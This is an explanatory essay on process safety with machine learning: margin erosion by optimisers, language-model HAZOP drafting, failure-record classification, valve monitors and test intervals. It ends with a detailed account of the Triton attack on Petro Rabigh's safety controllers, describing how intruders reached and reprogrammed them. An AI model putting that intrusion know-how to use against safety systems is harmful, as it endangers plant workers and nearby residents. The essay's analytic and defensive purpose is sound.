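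Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, points out that operators usually step in after an automatic layer has failed, so analysts cannot treat human error separately from equipment failure. For a gas–liquid separator, Wen multiplied standard LOPA values and got an accident probability of $10^{-7}$. A second model, which included stress, fatigue, training and the causes of equipment failure, gave between $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The two calculations used different inputs, some of them expert judgements, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of dependence alone. Wen counts conventional control and safety systems as AI, and studied those rather than learned controllers.

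Some studies calculate a lower risk because a plant is in a hazardous state for only part of the year. Suppose the supply pressure is high enough to burst a vessel only when a compressor runs at full load, which used to be 10 per cent of the time. If an optimiser runs the compressor at full load for 60 per cent of the year to use cheap electricity, the risk rises sixfold, even if the vessel's own setpoint never changes.

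### Better control, built-in limits and management of change

Control engineers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that the controller that makes a higher setpoint possible may also prevent upsets, for example by reducing the feed as soon as flow to the next unit begins to fall. Control Global lists better safety margins among the benefits of advanced control. Whether the vessel's owner gets that benefit depends on the setpoint. If the controller halves the size of every upset and the setpoint stays at 45 bar, only disturbances that would once have added 10 bar or more will cause a trip. If the owner raises the setpoint to 48 bar, disturbances that would once have added 4 bar will cause one, compared with 5 bar before the change. To keep the original protection at 48 bar, the controller would have to reduce every upset to two fifths of its former size. It may manage this for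 ordinary disturbances, but it can do little about a jammed valve or a power cut. Experiments and plant records are needed to show which effect is larger in practice.

Designers can also build the safety assumptions into the optimiser. They could require 12 minutes between alarm and trip, which would limit the setpoint to 46 bar and still give the owner 1 bar of benefit. That setpoint would also be just low enough for the vessel to absorb a 4 bar upset without tripping. CISA and its partners recommend safe operating bounds that can reveal when an AI system's behaviour has drifted. These limits need protection from the pressures that Rasmussen describes, because a manager who wants more production could ask an engineer to relax them.

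The safeguard against this is management of change, a formal procedure in which a company reviews the hazards of a modification before making it. A proposal to raise the setpoint from 45 to 48 bar should prompt the team to redo the LOPA, which would show that the operator would lose 8 minutes. The security agencies advise companies to put AI recommendations through their existing change procedures and to include the new ways an AI system can fail in their functional-safety work. If companies did this reliably, redoing the LOPA would address most of the argument against optimisation.

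Leveson doubts that they do. She says companies too often skip these procedures or apply them loosely, as at Moerdijk, and that the procedures also need to cover unplanned changes. A learned optimiser makes this harder because it may never propose a single obvious modification. If it raised the average pressure by 0.1 bar a month, the pressure would go from 45 to 48 bar in two and a half years without any step large enough to prompt a review. Retraining the optimiser could produce the same rise overnight.

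Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions behind a design and watching for signs that they no longer hold. For the vessel, staff could record the shortest time between alarm and trip, the hours spent above 46 bar and every demand on the trip. The original study implied 0.01 demands a year from a failed pressure loop. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the first two years is about 2 per cent, so a single such demand in that time would justify reopening the study.

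## The case for machine learning in hazard studies and proof testing

Reopening a hazard study takes several engineers away from other work, and the records they need are often poor. Some engineers want to use machine learning for this work, where it would have no control over the plant. They argue that conventional safety work is seriously flawed because teams miss scenarios, technicians record failures badly, and proof tests leave some faults undiscovered. A program could draft or check the worksheets, sort the failure records, or monitor a shutdown valve for signs of wear between tests. The gas vessel's trip would compare the pressure with 50 bar and close the valve as before.

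Mistakes in this work can still weaken the trip. If a study leaves out a scenario, nobody checks that the trip can handle it. If a program underestimates the failure rate, technicians may test the valve too rarely. Either mistake could go unnoticed for years, because the plant runs normally until it needs the trip.

### Drafting a HAZOP with a language model

A HAZOP team divides the plant into sections called nodes and combines each process variable with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For the gas vessel, one combination is "more pressure". The team lists its possible causes and consequences, the existing safeguards and what else the plant needs. Because the format is regular, a language model can fill it in from a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments.

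Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report that large language models produced about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. An engineer who spent three minutes checking each row would need ten hours. Because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison, they compare different models and workflows with one another and ask experts for a qualitative assessment.

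In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same diagram and prompt, then compared their worksheets with one written by experts. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Similarity scores can be high even when most scenarios are invalid because HAZOP worksheets share so much vocabulary. For example, "Feed valve fails open, causing more pressure" and "feed valve fails closed, causing more pressure" differ by one word, but only the first is true of the gas vessel.

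The similarity score therefore does not mean that the models found 86 per cent of the experts' hazards. Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate in the trial, only about 13 of these would be valid. If the experts had listed 20 scenarios, including all 13, Gemini would have found 65 per cent of them.

The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, but general training and similar measures earn no credit in LOPA. A worksheet with several safeguards in every row may therefore contain few that a LOPA team can use.

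Newer models probably do better. In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 designed an ammonia plant, including a HAZOP that cost about $12 in model use. One row covers a furnace that overheats because its temperature controller reads low. The agents listed that controller's high-temperature alarm as a safeguard but gave it no credit, because it belongs to the loop that failed. Several of the fuel-depot studies after Buncefield wrongly gave credit in such cases. The agents also recommended an independent trip. But no HAZOP team has reviewed the worksheet, so a few good rows do not show how many others are wrong or what is missing.

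Expert reviews of earlier models were mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one trial in which 64 per cent of a model's responses contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. According to the consultancy SynergenOG, a 2026 paper in *Safety Science* found that hazard identification scores varied across three runs of the same scenarios.

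### Reducing false and missing entries

Better prompts help, but they do not eliminate errors. *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes a trial in which developers considerably improved a tool called HAZOP.AI by adjusting its instructions over a week. The tool still sometimes listed failures that were not credible or reached conclusions that its information could not support. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tested more elaborate prompts on a portable water production unit and had experts on the system judge the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the results.

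Some errors arise because the model lacks information about the plant. Purdue University's *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI* recommends training it on process information and earlier hazard studies. The model would then learn which safeguards the company uses, but it could also learn to repeat the company's past omissions.

*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes a program that takes the nodes and safeguards from plant documents and then simulates failures, such as a stuck valve or a loss of cooling, on copies of a process model. For the gas vessel, this would show that a closed feed valve lowers the pressure. The simulation can only test failures that someone has listed, and its results depend on how well the model matches the plant.

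Other designs give the language model less to do. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS has engineers approve a description of the system before the model suggests any hazards. Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models* promotes a method in which people hold the meeting as usual and a model writes up the worksheet from the transcript. The consultancy reports that this significantly shortens meetings. Since the team still does the analysis, the main risk is that the model records a decision wrongly.

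Siddique cites research in which language models did well at imagining hazards but had difficulty with numerical risk assessment, so layer of protection analysis (LOPA) needs a different division of work. An ordinary program can do the multiplication and catch slips such as Company E's wrong test interval. A language model could be more useful for searching drawings and maintenance notes for parts that two layers share. Engineers would then check each shared part on the drawings before changing the credit.

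### Sorting failure records

A trip's calculated reliability depends on how often its parts develop dangerous hidden faults, and engineers estimate that rate by counting past failures. When a shutdown valve sticks during a test, a technician writes a notification in the maintenance system and chooses a failure mode from a list. These records can be poor. Ottermo, Håbrekke and colleagues (2021) report in *Technical Language Processing for Efficient Classification of Failure Events* that technicians on one Norwegian offshore facility chose "other" or "unknown" for more than half of the notifications over six months.

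The useful details are often in the free text, which may mix Norwegian, Danish, Swedish and English. Specialists classified almost 30,000 notifications by hand to calculate failure rates for an industry handbook. Ottermo and her colleagues at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, estimate that this work took about four person-years.

The proposed method gives each notification two labels, one for how the device failed and one for how the failure was discovered. If a valve fails to close in a routine test, it had a dangerous hidden fault. If an alarm reports a fault as soon as it occurs, technicians can usually repair it quickly, so it adds little to the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Some labels depend on the valve's purpose. A leak through a closed valve is dangerous if the valve has to seal tightly, but may not matter otherwise. A program therefore needs the valve's safety requirements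 as well as the technician's note.

Machine learning also needs examples to learn from. Ottermo and colleagues asked 20 people who worked with safety equipment to label notifications about shutdown valves. They planned to use 80 notifications but cut the number to 25 because time was short. Having several people label the same notifications shows which distinctions experts disagree on, and a program cannot reliably learn those distinctions.

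SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have continued this work. *Towards standardized reporting and failure classification of safety equipment* (Lee, Ottermo and colleagues, 2023) presents a semi-automated process that combines fixed rules with language processing. SINTEF's *Potential for automated follow-up of safety equipment* also suggests showing technicians help texts as they write, which would improve the records. A current project, which Lundteigen and Håbrekke (2026) presented in March, is developing formats that would let companies share failure data and update the handbook from it.

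*AI in maintenance management in Equinor*, a presentation by Landstad and Knutsen, describes a language model that reads each notification and picks the failed part from a fixed list. The maintenance system has no field for the failed part, so staff have identified it by hand and with simple word searches. The model can also use the longer description that technicians write. The presentation gives no accuracy figures, and accuracy can be a misleading measure for rare failures.

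Suppose a company has 100 shutdown valves and collects 1,000 notifications about them in five years. Eight of these describe dangerous hidden faults, so the true rate is eight faults in 500 valve-years, or 0.016 a year for each valve. A program finds seven of the eight but also wrongly flags about ten of the other 992 notifications, or 1 per cent. Counting the flags would give the company 17 faults and a rate of 0.034, about twice the true figure. A program that called every notification harmless would be 99.2 per cent accurate and give a failure rate of zero.

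The program is much more useful if an engineer reads the 17 flagged notes and removes the ten false ones. That leaves seven faults and a rate of 0.014, which is close to the true rate, and it takes a small part of the original effort. The missed fault is harder to find. A random check of 100 of the unflagged notes would have only about a one in ten chance of including it. A company could lower the program's threshold so that it flags more notes and misses fewer faults.

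Myklebust and colleagues would apply the same kind of help to demands on the safety system, which could show whether a new optimiser had made those demands more frequent. *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, by Håbrekke, Hauge and Lundteigen, covers the next step, using a plant's own records to update failure rates and choose test intervals.

### How much a weaker test costs

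Owners would like to test less often, because a full test may mean stopping production. The vessel's trip develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate of 0.0175 a year, and with a full test every year its PFD is 0.0088. Testing every three years instead triples the PFD to 0.026. The trip then falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1, and the vessel no longer meets its target of one rupture in a million years.

A yearly test that misses some faults can be worse. Let $c$ be the share of dangerous faults that the yearly test finds, known as its coverage. Technicians find these faults every $T_1$ years, while the others stay hidden until a full test every $T_2$ years. The average PFD is then

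$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx c\,\frac{\lambda T_1}{2} + (1-c)\,\frac{\lambda T_2}{2}.$$

If the yearly test finds 70 per cent of the faults and the plant does a full test every ten years, the faults that the yearly test finds contribute 0.006 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the faults it misses contribute 0.026. The missed faults account for about four fifths of the total PFD of 0.032. To bring the PFD back below 0.01, the owner would have to do the full test about every 17 months.

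### Watching valves and sensors between tests

A learned monitor could find some shutdown valve faults earlier. During a partial-stroke test, the safety system releases enough air from the actuator to move the valve slightly, perhaps by a tenth of its travel, while instruments record the air pressure and the valve's position. If the stem is becoming stiff, the pressure has to fall further before the valve moves. The monitor is trained on recordings from a healthy valve and flags new ones that differ, ideally before the valve sticks.

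A machine-learning monitor can check a transmitter by predicting its reading from other measurements. For a pressure vessel, it might use the control loop's transmitter and the flows in and out. If the safety trip's transmitter reads 40 bar and the prediction is 46, one of the instruments probably needs attention. This check fails if deposits have blocked the connections to both transmitters, because their readings may still agree. Faults may also be harder to detect when a good optimiser controls the plant. A stuck transmitter is easy to spot when the pressure varies, but its reading looks almost normal when the optimiser holds the pressure steady.

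How much a monitor helps depends on which faults it finds. The table starts from the vessel's trip and assumes that the monitor reports faults immediately and staff repair them at once.

| Testing and monitoring | PFD | Ruptures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 0.0088 | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Full test every three years | 0.026 | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 70% test every year, full test every ten years | 0.032 | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
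| The same, with a monitor that finds every fault the yearly test would find | 0.026 | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| The same, with a monitor that finds half of the faults the yearly test misses | 0.019 | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The monitor in the last row reduces the risk more than the one in the fourth row, although it finds only 15 per cent of all faults and the other finds 70 per cent. This is because the faults it finds would otherwise stay hidden for up to ten years. A monitor that relies on partial strokes is likely to resemble the one in the fourth row, because a partial stroke cannot show whether the valve seals.

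### Evidence for a longer interval

Suppose the owner wants to run a full test every three years instead of every year, and to use a monitor to keep the PFD at 0.0088. If the monitor finds a share $m$ of dangerous faults and staff repair them at once, the PFD is $(1-m) \times 0.026$, so the monitor must find two thirds of the faults. If detection and repair take a month on average, it must find about 71 per cent.

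The company can gather the evidence from its yearly tests while they continue. It could run the monitor for several years without acting on its output, and record its assessment of each valve before technicians begin the full test. It then has to compare these assessments with the test results, counting every fault the test finds, including those the supplier did not design the monitor to detect.

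Collecting enough faults to judge the monitor would take years. If it finds all of the first eight, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it finds at least two thirds of all faults. If it misses one, the company needs 13 faults in total to be equally confident. At 0.0175 faults a year, a single trip would take about 450 years to produce eight, while 100 similar trips would take about four and a half. Engineers could get results faster by installing damaged parts on a test bench, but those faults may be easier to recognise than ones that develop naturally.

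The evidence applies to the version of the monitor that the company tested, and to valves in similar service. It may no longer apply after an update to the monitor or a change of gas. A longer interval between tests also leaves fewer chances to detect a decline in the monitor's performance. The owner could test a third of the valves each year, so that new results arrive annually even though each valve is tested only once every three years.

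Like the optimiser, the monitor should be able to read data from the trip but not alter the trip itself, so the safety system has to run the partial-stroke valve tests on a fixed schedule. If the monitor fails, the plant loses some information, and if it raises a false alarm, a technician wastes a visit, but the trip works as before in both cases.

### One blind spot in the optimiser and the hazard study

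The main objection to using machine learning in safety work is that it may share the weaknesses of the machine learning that controls the plant. Suppose engineers train the vessel's optimiser on a simulator built from two years of plant data. In that time, the outlet never closed while the feed was fully open. In the simulator, the pressure in this state rises at 15 bar a minute, but in the real vessel it would rise at 30 bar a minute. The optimiser may therefore treat the state as safe enough to use.

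If a HAZOP tool uses the same simulator as the optimiser, it will accept a trip that takes 45 seconds, although the real vessel would rupture before the valve closed. A single wrong number in the simulator therefore makes the optimiser more likely to cause the event and leaves the trip too slow to stop it.

This is a common-cause failure, and the arithmetic is similar to that for two transmitters. If the optimiser mishandles 10 per cent of dangerous states, the hazard study misses 10 per cent, and their errors are independent, both go wrong in 1 per cent of those states. If half of each system's errors come from the same gap in the data, both go wrong in just over 5 per cent.

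A similar problem arises when one language model checks another's work. In Schweidtmann's ammonia project, the reviewers ran on the same model as the designers. They found real defects. For example, several heat exchangers had a large pressure difference between their two sides, and the designers had not considered a burst tube. The reviewers sent work back 13 times and recorded 93 findings, but Schweidtmann does not regard the findings as independent. They show only what the model catches in its own work, and an engineer might have noticed other things.

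Schweidtmann also tested a set of fixed rules that check the plant files without a language model. The rules caught all 19 faults that the testers wrote while looking at them. A separate agent session that could not see the rules wrote 12 more faults, and the rules identified only four. They caught a trip that shared its transmitter with the control loop. They did not identify a relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure, though they reported that something had changed, and they gave no signal for a valve altered to fail open. Since a language model wrote the 12 faults, the test may leave out mistakes that such models tend not to generate.

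### People, other models and later checking

A human team reviewing an AI's draft hazard study can add information missing from the data, such as an operator's memory of the day an outlet stuck. But the draft also influences what reviewers look for. Siddique argues that they spend their time checking the listed hazards, search less for others, and doubt any hazard that the AI left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

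Siddique gives an example in which a person working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI finds 65 per cent. When the person reviews the AI's draft, these pressures leave only about a tenth of their ability to find what it missed. Together they find

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.10 \times 0.85 \approx 0.68,$$

which is worse than the person alone. If the person finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI for additions, the result is 90 per cent. Siddique chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The paper says that starting with the AI would do no harm if it found 74 per cent of the hazards, but the formula gives 84 per cent.

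Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants that gives the general concern some support. AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This result may not carry over to hazard studies, because the consultants did business tasks, and a HAZOP team has several specialists and a chair who can ask what the draft has left out. A trial that gave some teams a draft and others a blank worksheet would show whether it does.

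Another reply is to use a different model for the hazard study. This removes errors peculiar to one model, but models from different companies can still share weaknesses. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models from different developers on 60 scenarios. When one sensor crossed its limit, the models answered almost perfectly. When several readings rose together but each stayed below its limit, they consistently gave no precautionary warning. On the gas vessel, a slightly high pressure, a rising feed flow and a falling outlet flow could be such a case. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both well behind the best current systems, so newer ones may not share this weakness, but the result shows that using models from different developers does not guarantee different errors.

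In Siddique's model of people and an AI working independently, three people and an AI together find 88 per cent of the hazards, and almost all the hazards they miss are in blind spots they all share. Removing the AI lowers the total by less than 0.2 percentage points. On these figures, an extra analyst is again worth having mainly if it works from different information. For the vessel, that might mean incident reports from other plants or a pressure calculated from the pipe sizes without the simulator.

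A company can also use the model only as a checker, after the human team has finished. The team's scenarios then stay in the study whatever the model produces, so a poor model mostly wastes the time people spend rejecting its suggestions. It could still do harm if managers treated a clean result as proof that the study was complete. Schweidtmann's project shows how this could happen. After an agent raised the plant's capacity by 20 per cent, the checks reported no errors, although nobody had resized the equipment and 36 pipes exceeded their design velocities.

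The team can also apply the study to the learned controller. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, treat data collection and labelling as nodes, as they would a pipe or a pump, so the guide word "less" means too little data. They tried the method on an underwater vehicle, but it would suit the gas vessel too. At the node for training data, the team would ask which combinations of valve positions were missing from the plant's records, and might find that the closed outlet was among them.

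### What standards and professional bodies accept

Existing standards allow these uses but require the owner to justify them. According to Ottermo and colleagues, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires reliability data to be credible, traceable, documented and justified, and to come from similar devices in similar conditions. A learned classifier could meet this requirement if engineers can trace each counted failure to the original notification. A supplier's general claim about a monitor's accuracy would be much weaker evidence for a longer test interval.

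The committee draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, part of the planned successor to TR 5469, has an annex on AI-based software tools. Siddique objects that the annex covers whether a tool's output is right and whether people can catch its errors, but not how a plausible draft changes which hazards people think of. Siddique would have assessors ask whether the team or the AI worked first and how much of the final study came from the AI. Two identical worksheets could deserve different trust if one team had searched for hazards itself and the other had only edited an AI draft.

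European law may also treat the uses differently. Myklebust and colleagues quote the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A program that drafts worksheets probably doesn't fit this description. A monitor that lets an operator postpone a shutdown valve's proof test is harder to classify.

The International Society of Automation hosted the talk by Myklebust and colleagues, and the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium included the trial by Fulford and colleagues, though neither amounts to an endorsement. Myklebust and colleagues recommend starting with repetitive or simple tasks that take a long time because the information is hard to gather. Sorting failure notifications fits that description well, and an engineer can check each answer against the technician's note. Finding a scenario that nobody has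 thought of is not that kind of task, and engineers have no list of correct answers to check the results against.

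## The Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia reached the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency and installed their own software on them. The software, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, is the first publicly known malware made for safety controllers. The attack matters for learned controllers because the safety systems beneath them are supposed to be out of reach of everything on the control side, and this plant's safety system could be reached from there. The plant shut down twice without physical damage, but whether the safety system prevented damage depends on why it tripped.

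### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The complex belongs to Petro Rabigh, a joint venture of Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical on the Red Sea coast. E&E News described the attack there in a 2019 investigation, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) also names the company. The later US indictment does not name it, according to Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery*.

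Petro Rabigh's safety instrumented system (SIS) used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result. As Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains, if one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. The controllers at Petro Rabigh protected a set of burners and a sulphur recovery unit, which handles hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill within moments.

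On 2 June 2017, one controller tripped and stopped the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site, took it to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the trip to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week.

At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six controllers tripped. The operators had seen nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This outage lasted ten days, and Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at $938,000. That seems far too low for a full shutdown, because a company with annual sales of over $9 billion takes in about $1 million an hour. It is unclear how much of the complex stopped, because E&E News reports a partial shutdown and the laboratory describes a complete one.

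### How investigators found the malware

Julian Gutmanis, who led the first outside investigation, initially heard that the August shutdown was a mechanical problem. On Jack Rhysider's podcast Darknet Diaries, he recalled that someone mentioned odd logins late on a Friday, and he asked to fly out at once. He arrived about two weeks after the shutdown, after managers had already restarted the plant without knowing the cause.

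The controllers' logs showed that someone had sent them new programming on a weekend evening, when the plant had approved no changes. Gutmanis's team compared the engineers' copy of the safety program with the one running on the controllers and found differences in the inputs and outputs. They suspected an employee or contractor. Then Naser Aldossary, another team member, noticed that a folder on an engineering workstation was named after a printer maker whose printers the plant did not use. The folder contained the malware. The team used firewall records to trace the connection back through the plant's networks to someone outside.

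The team copied the workstation's contents, and when they looked at the machine again, the files were gone. The intruders were still active. E&E News reports that when the company introduced login codes sent by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers in its records to receive the codes themselves. They also went back to a file server to see how the plant was responding, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

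Estimates of when the attackers first got in differ widely. Idaho National Laboratory dates their entry to May 2017 at the latest. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that they spent at least a year on the corporate network before reaching the SIS. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told Rhysider that they first broke in during 2014, studied the safety system, left, and returned in 2017 with software made for it.

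### What the malware could do and why the controllers tripped

Triton had two parts. One ran on an ordinary computer in the plant and communicated with a safety controller much as Schneider's own engineering software does. The other went into the controller's memory and let the intruders read and change what the controller was running. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) concludes that an attacker could use the malware to reprogram the controller freely. It worked only on one controller model with certain firmware versions. Later analysis found that it exploited a previously unknown flaw in the product, although Dragos had first reported that it exploited none.

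Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware for the security firm FireEye, calls it passive because it did nothing until it received a command. A proof test could therefore miss such malware. If it were in the gas vessel's trip, a technician could apply 50 bar to the transmitter, watch the shutdown valve close and record a pass. The formula $\lambda T/2$ for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that a test finds the hidden fault, but an intruder could leave the trip working for the test and disable it the next day.

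Voting between the three processors doesn't solve this problem either. It catches a random fault in one of them, but if all three receive the same altered program, they will all produce the same wrong output.

At Petro Rabigh, the controllers' redundant processors compared their program code and found a mismatch, so the controllers moved to a safe state and stopped the process. The FBI attributes the mismatch to bugs in the malware. The controllers had detected a fault in themselves, and there was no dangerous pressure or gas level.

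### Four conditions that let the intruders in

**A network path from the control side.** A badly configured firewall let the intruders into the corporate network, and they then moved to the control network and on to the safety equipment. Jeffries and colleagues say that the company had not properly separated the safety network from the rest. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) assumes that no single cause can disable the control system, the alarm and the trip together, but an intruder who could move between these systems could disable all three. Separate transmitters and valves, which protect against a stuck sensor, would have made no difference.

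Engineers need a workstation that can load programs into the safety controllers that trip a plant. At Petro Rabigh, an outsider could control that workstation remotely, so the assumption that only authorised engineers change the safety logic no longer held. The workstation also created a risk of common-cause failure, because the intruders could use it to alter six controllers that had separate processors and power supplies. They needed stolen passwords and custom software to get this access. A company that lets an AI agent use the same workstation gives the agent much of that access from the start.

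Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch. The controller refuses changes to its program when the key is in the "run" position and accepts them when it is in "program". Network commands are not supposed to be able to override the key, but it protects the controller only if somebody turns it back to "run". Rhysider reports that changing the key's position took a ten-minute walk each way, and that operators received an alarm every day about keys in the wrong position and cleared it. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers left in "program".

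Suppose engineers change a controller's program ten times a year, each change takes two hours, and they always turn the key back afterwards. The controller then accepts changes for 20 hours out of 8,760, or 0.2 per cent of the year. That would stop an intruder who had only one evening. Intruders who stayed for a year would have ten opportunities, and CISA found that once the malware was in place, it accepted commands whatever the position of the key. Plants therefore need both the key and a way to detect intruders before the next change.

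The first trip, in June, looked like an equipment fault. Reliability engineering treats most equipment failures as random, so the natural response to a controller that trips for no visible reason is to test it, replace it and restart. But intruders had caused the June trip, which gave the plant two months' warning. Analysts told E&E News that this was a missed opportunity. The intruders used those two months to test their software repeatedly.

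This is easier to see now than it was in June 2017, when nobody had publicly reported malware in a safety controller. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs of the intrusion that preceded the August shutdown and considers 14 of them relatively easy to notice, but it compiled the list knowing what had happened. A more realistic rule would be to compare the running program with the approved copy whenever the SIS trips without a process upset or failed part to explain it. That comparison found differences in August and might have found them in June, if the altered program was still in the controller's memory.

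Gutmanis said that after a restart like the one in August, managers who have already paid for one outage are reluctant to shut down again, even when they learn that a skilled intruder is in the plant. Aldossary remembered walking outside and wondering whether the air was safe to breathe, because the safety system for the sulphur unit could no longer be trusted. A LOPA study done before the attack would still have credited that system in full.

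### Who did it

Iran was an early suspect because it was a rival of Saudi Arabia and a group linked to it had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. In October 2018, FireEye instead linked the attack to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state institute in Moscow. Part of its evidence was that someone had used an internet address registered to the institute to read reports about Triton and to support the attackers' operations. FireEye had "high confidence" in the link but said it had no specific proof that the institute had or had not written the malware.

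Lee thought private firms claim "high confidence" too freely. In his experience, government analysts would also want intercepted communications or human sources before making that claim. He argued that governments, which can obtain such evidence, should settle the question.

The US government then accused the institute. RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported that the Treasury imposed sanctions on it on 23 October 2020. In March 2022, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says that installing Triton caused a fault that led to both emergency shutdowns. It adds that in 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the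 refineries' owner. These are allegations, not court findings, but they agree with FireEye's separate investigation.

### What the attackers wanted

FireEye considered three possible aims, which the gas vessel can illustrate. The attackers could lower the trip setting from 50 bar to 40, which would stop production without danger. They could raise it to 80 bar and do nothing else. The vessel would then run normally until the pressure loop failed on its own, and the calculated rupture frequency would rise from once in about 1.1 million years to once in 10,000 years. Or they could raise the trip setting and also force the feed valve open, leaving only the relief valve to prevent a rupture.

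FireEye favoured the explanation that the attackers aimed to cause physical damage. According to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*, they already had access to the control system and could have halted production from there without attacking the SIS. CISA thinks it very likely that someone built a second tool to disturb the process while Triton kept the SIS from responding.

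This argument makes a simple shutdown an unlikely aim, but the attackers had not necessarily decided to cause an explosion. They may have been practising on a live plant, or they may have wanted the ability to cause an explosion in a future conflict, a possibility that CERT-EU (2019) raises for attacks of this kind. Dragos pointed out in 2017 that causing damage is much harder than causing a shutdown, because the attacker has to know the process in detail and find a hazard with no mechanical protection behind the SIS.

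| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders altered safety controllers from a workstation | Recovered malware, controller logs, firewall records | Documented |
| They did not mean to trip the plant | Bugs in the malware, and their efforts to stay hidden | Well-supported inference |
| A Russian state institute was involved | FireEye's analysis, US sanctions and indictment | Formal accusation, with part of the evidence public |
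| A second tool existed to disturb the process | Triton would be most useful alongside one | Inference; nobody has reported finding it |
| They intended to damage the plant or kill people | They chose the SIS when they could already stop the plant | Inference; the final aim is unknown |

Lee told Rhysider that the group had shown both the intent and the capability to attack human life. The capability is well established and the intent is plausible, but the recovered files contain no program for causing damage and are also consistent with a rehearsal.

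### Whether the safety system worked

The SIS arguably did its job. Its controllers are designed to stop the process when they detect that they may no longer be reliable, and they did so twice. Dragos noted in its first report that an attacker can break a system's security without breaking its safety, as long as the system still fails safe. The design also made the attack riskier for the intruders. A faulty program on an ordinary controller might have run unnoticed or simply crashed, but here it stopped a refinery, and the second stoppage brought in investigators.

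The other reading is that the attackers' mistakes saved the plant. The controllers reacted to an inconsistency that malware without bugs might not have caused. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, the first version of the US government's analysis, warned that there was no reason to assume the bugs were still there. The 2019 version is more worrying because testers corrected the known bugs in the part of the malware that sits in the controller's memory and confirmed that an attacker could then run any program on the controller.

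The second reading is better supported. Both shutdowns were what engineers call spurious trips, since no pressure, temperature or gas level had crossed a limit. They show that the controllers could detect some errors in their own programming, but they are no evidence that a controller with working malware would have closed a valve when needed. The government's test suggests that the attacker could have prevented the valve from closing.

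The outcome is also not very reassuring, since the world learned about Triton because it malfunctioned. A version without the bugs could sit in a controller for years because, according to Rhysider, these machines often run for more than ten years without a restart. The plant would look no different until somebody used the program. The number of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to the number of compromised controllers.

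### Changes to the equipment and the networks

Schneider released a corrected version of the controller's software in June 2018, and newer models have stronger security. The FBI warned in 2022 that some plants were still using older, vulnerable versions. Schneider also offered to check customers' controllers for the malware, but ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* says that from February 2019 this required a support contract.

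Newer controllers can also require a digital certificate before they accept a program. CISA considers this a stopgap, because the certificates are on the engineering workstation and an intruder who controls the workstation could use them. The older method, accepting programs only from listed network addresses, has the same weakness, since the workstation's address has to be on the list. CISA therefore mainly advises keeping attackers from reaching the safety equipment.

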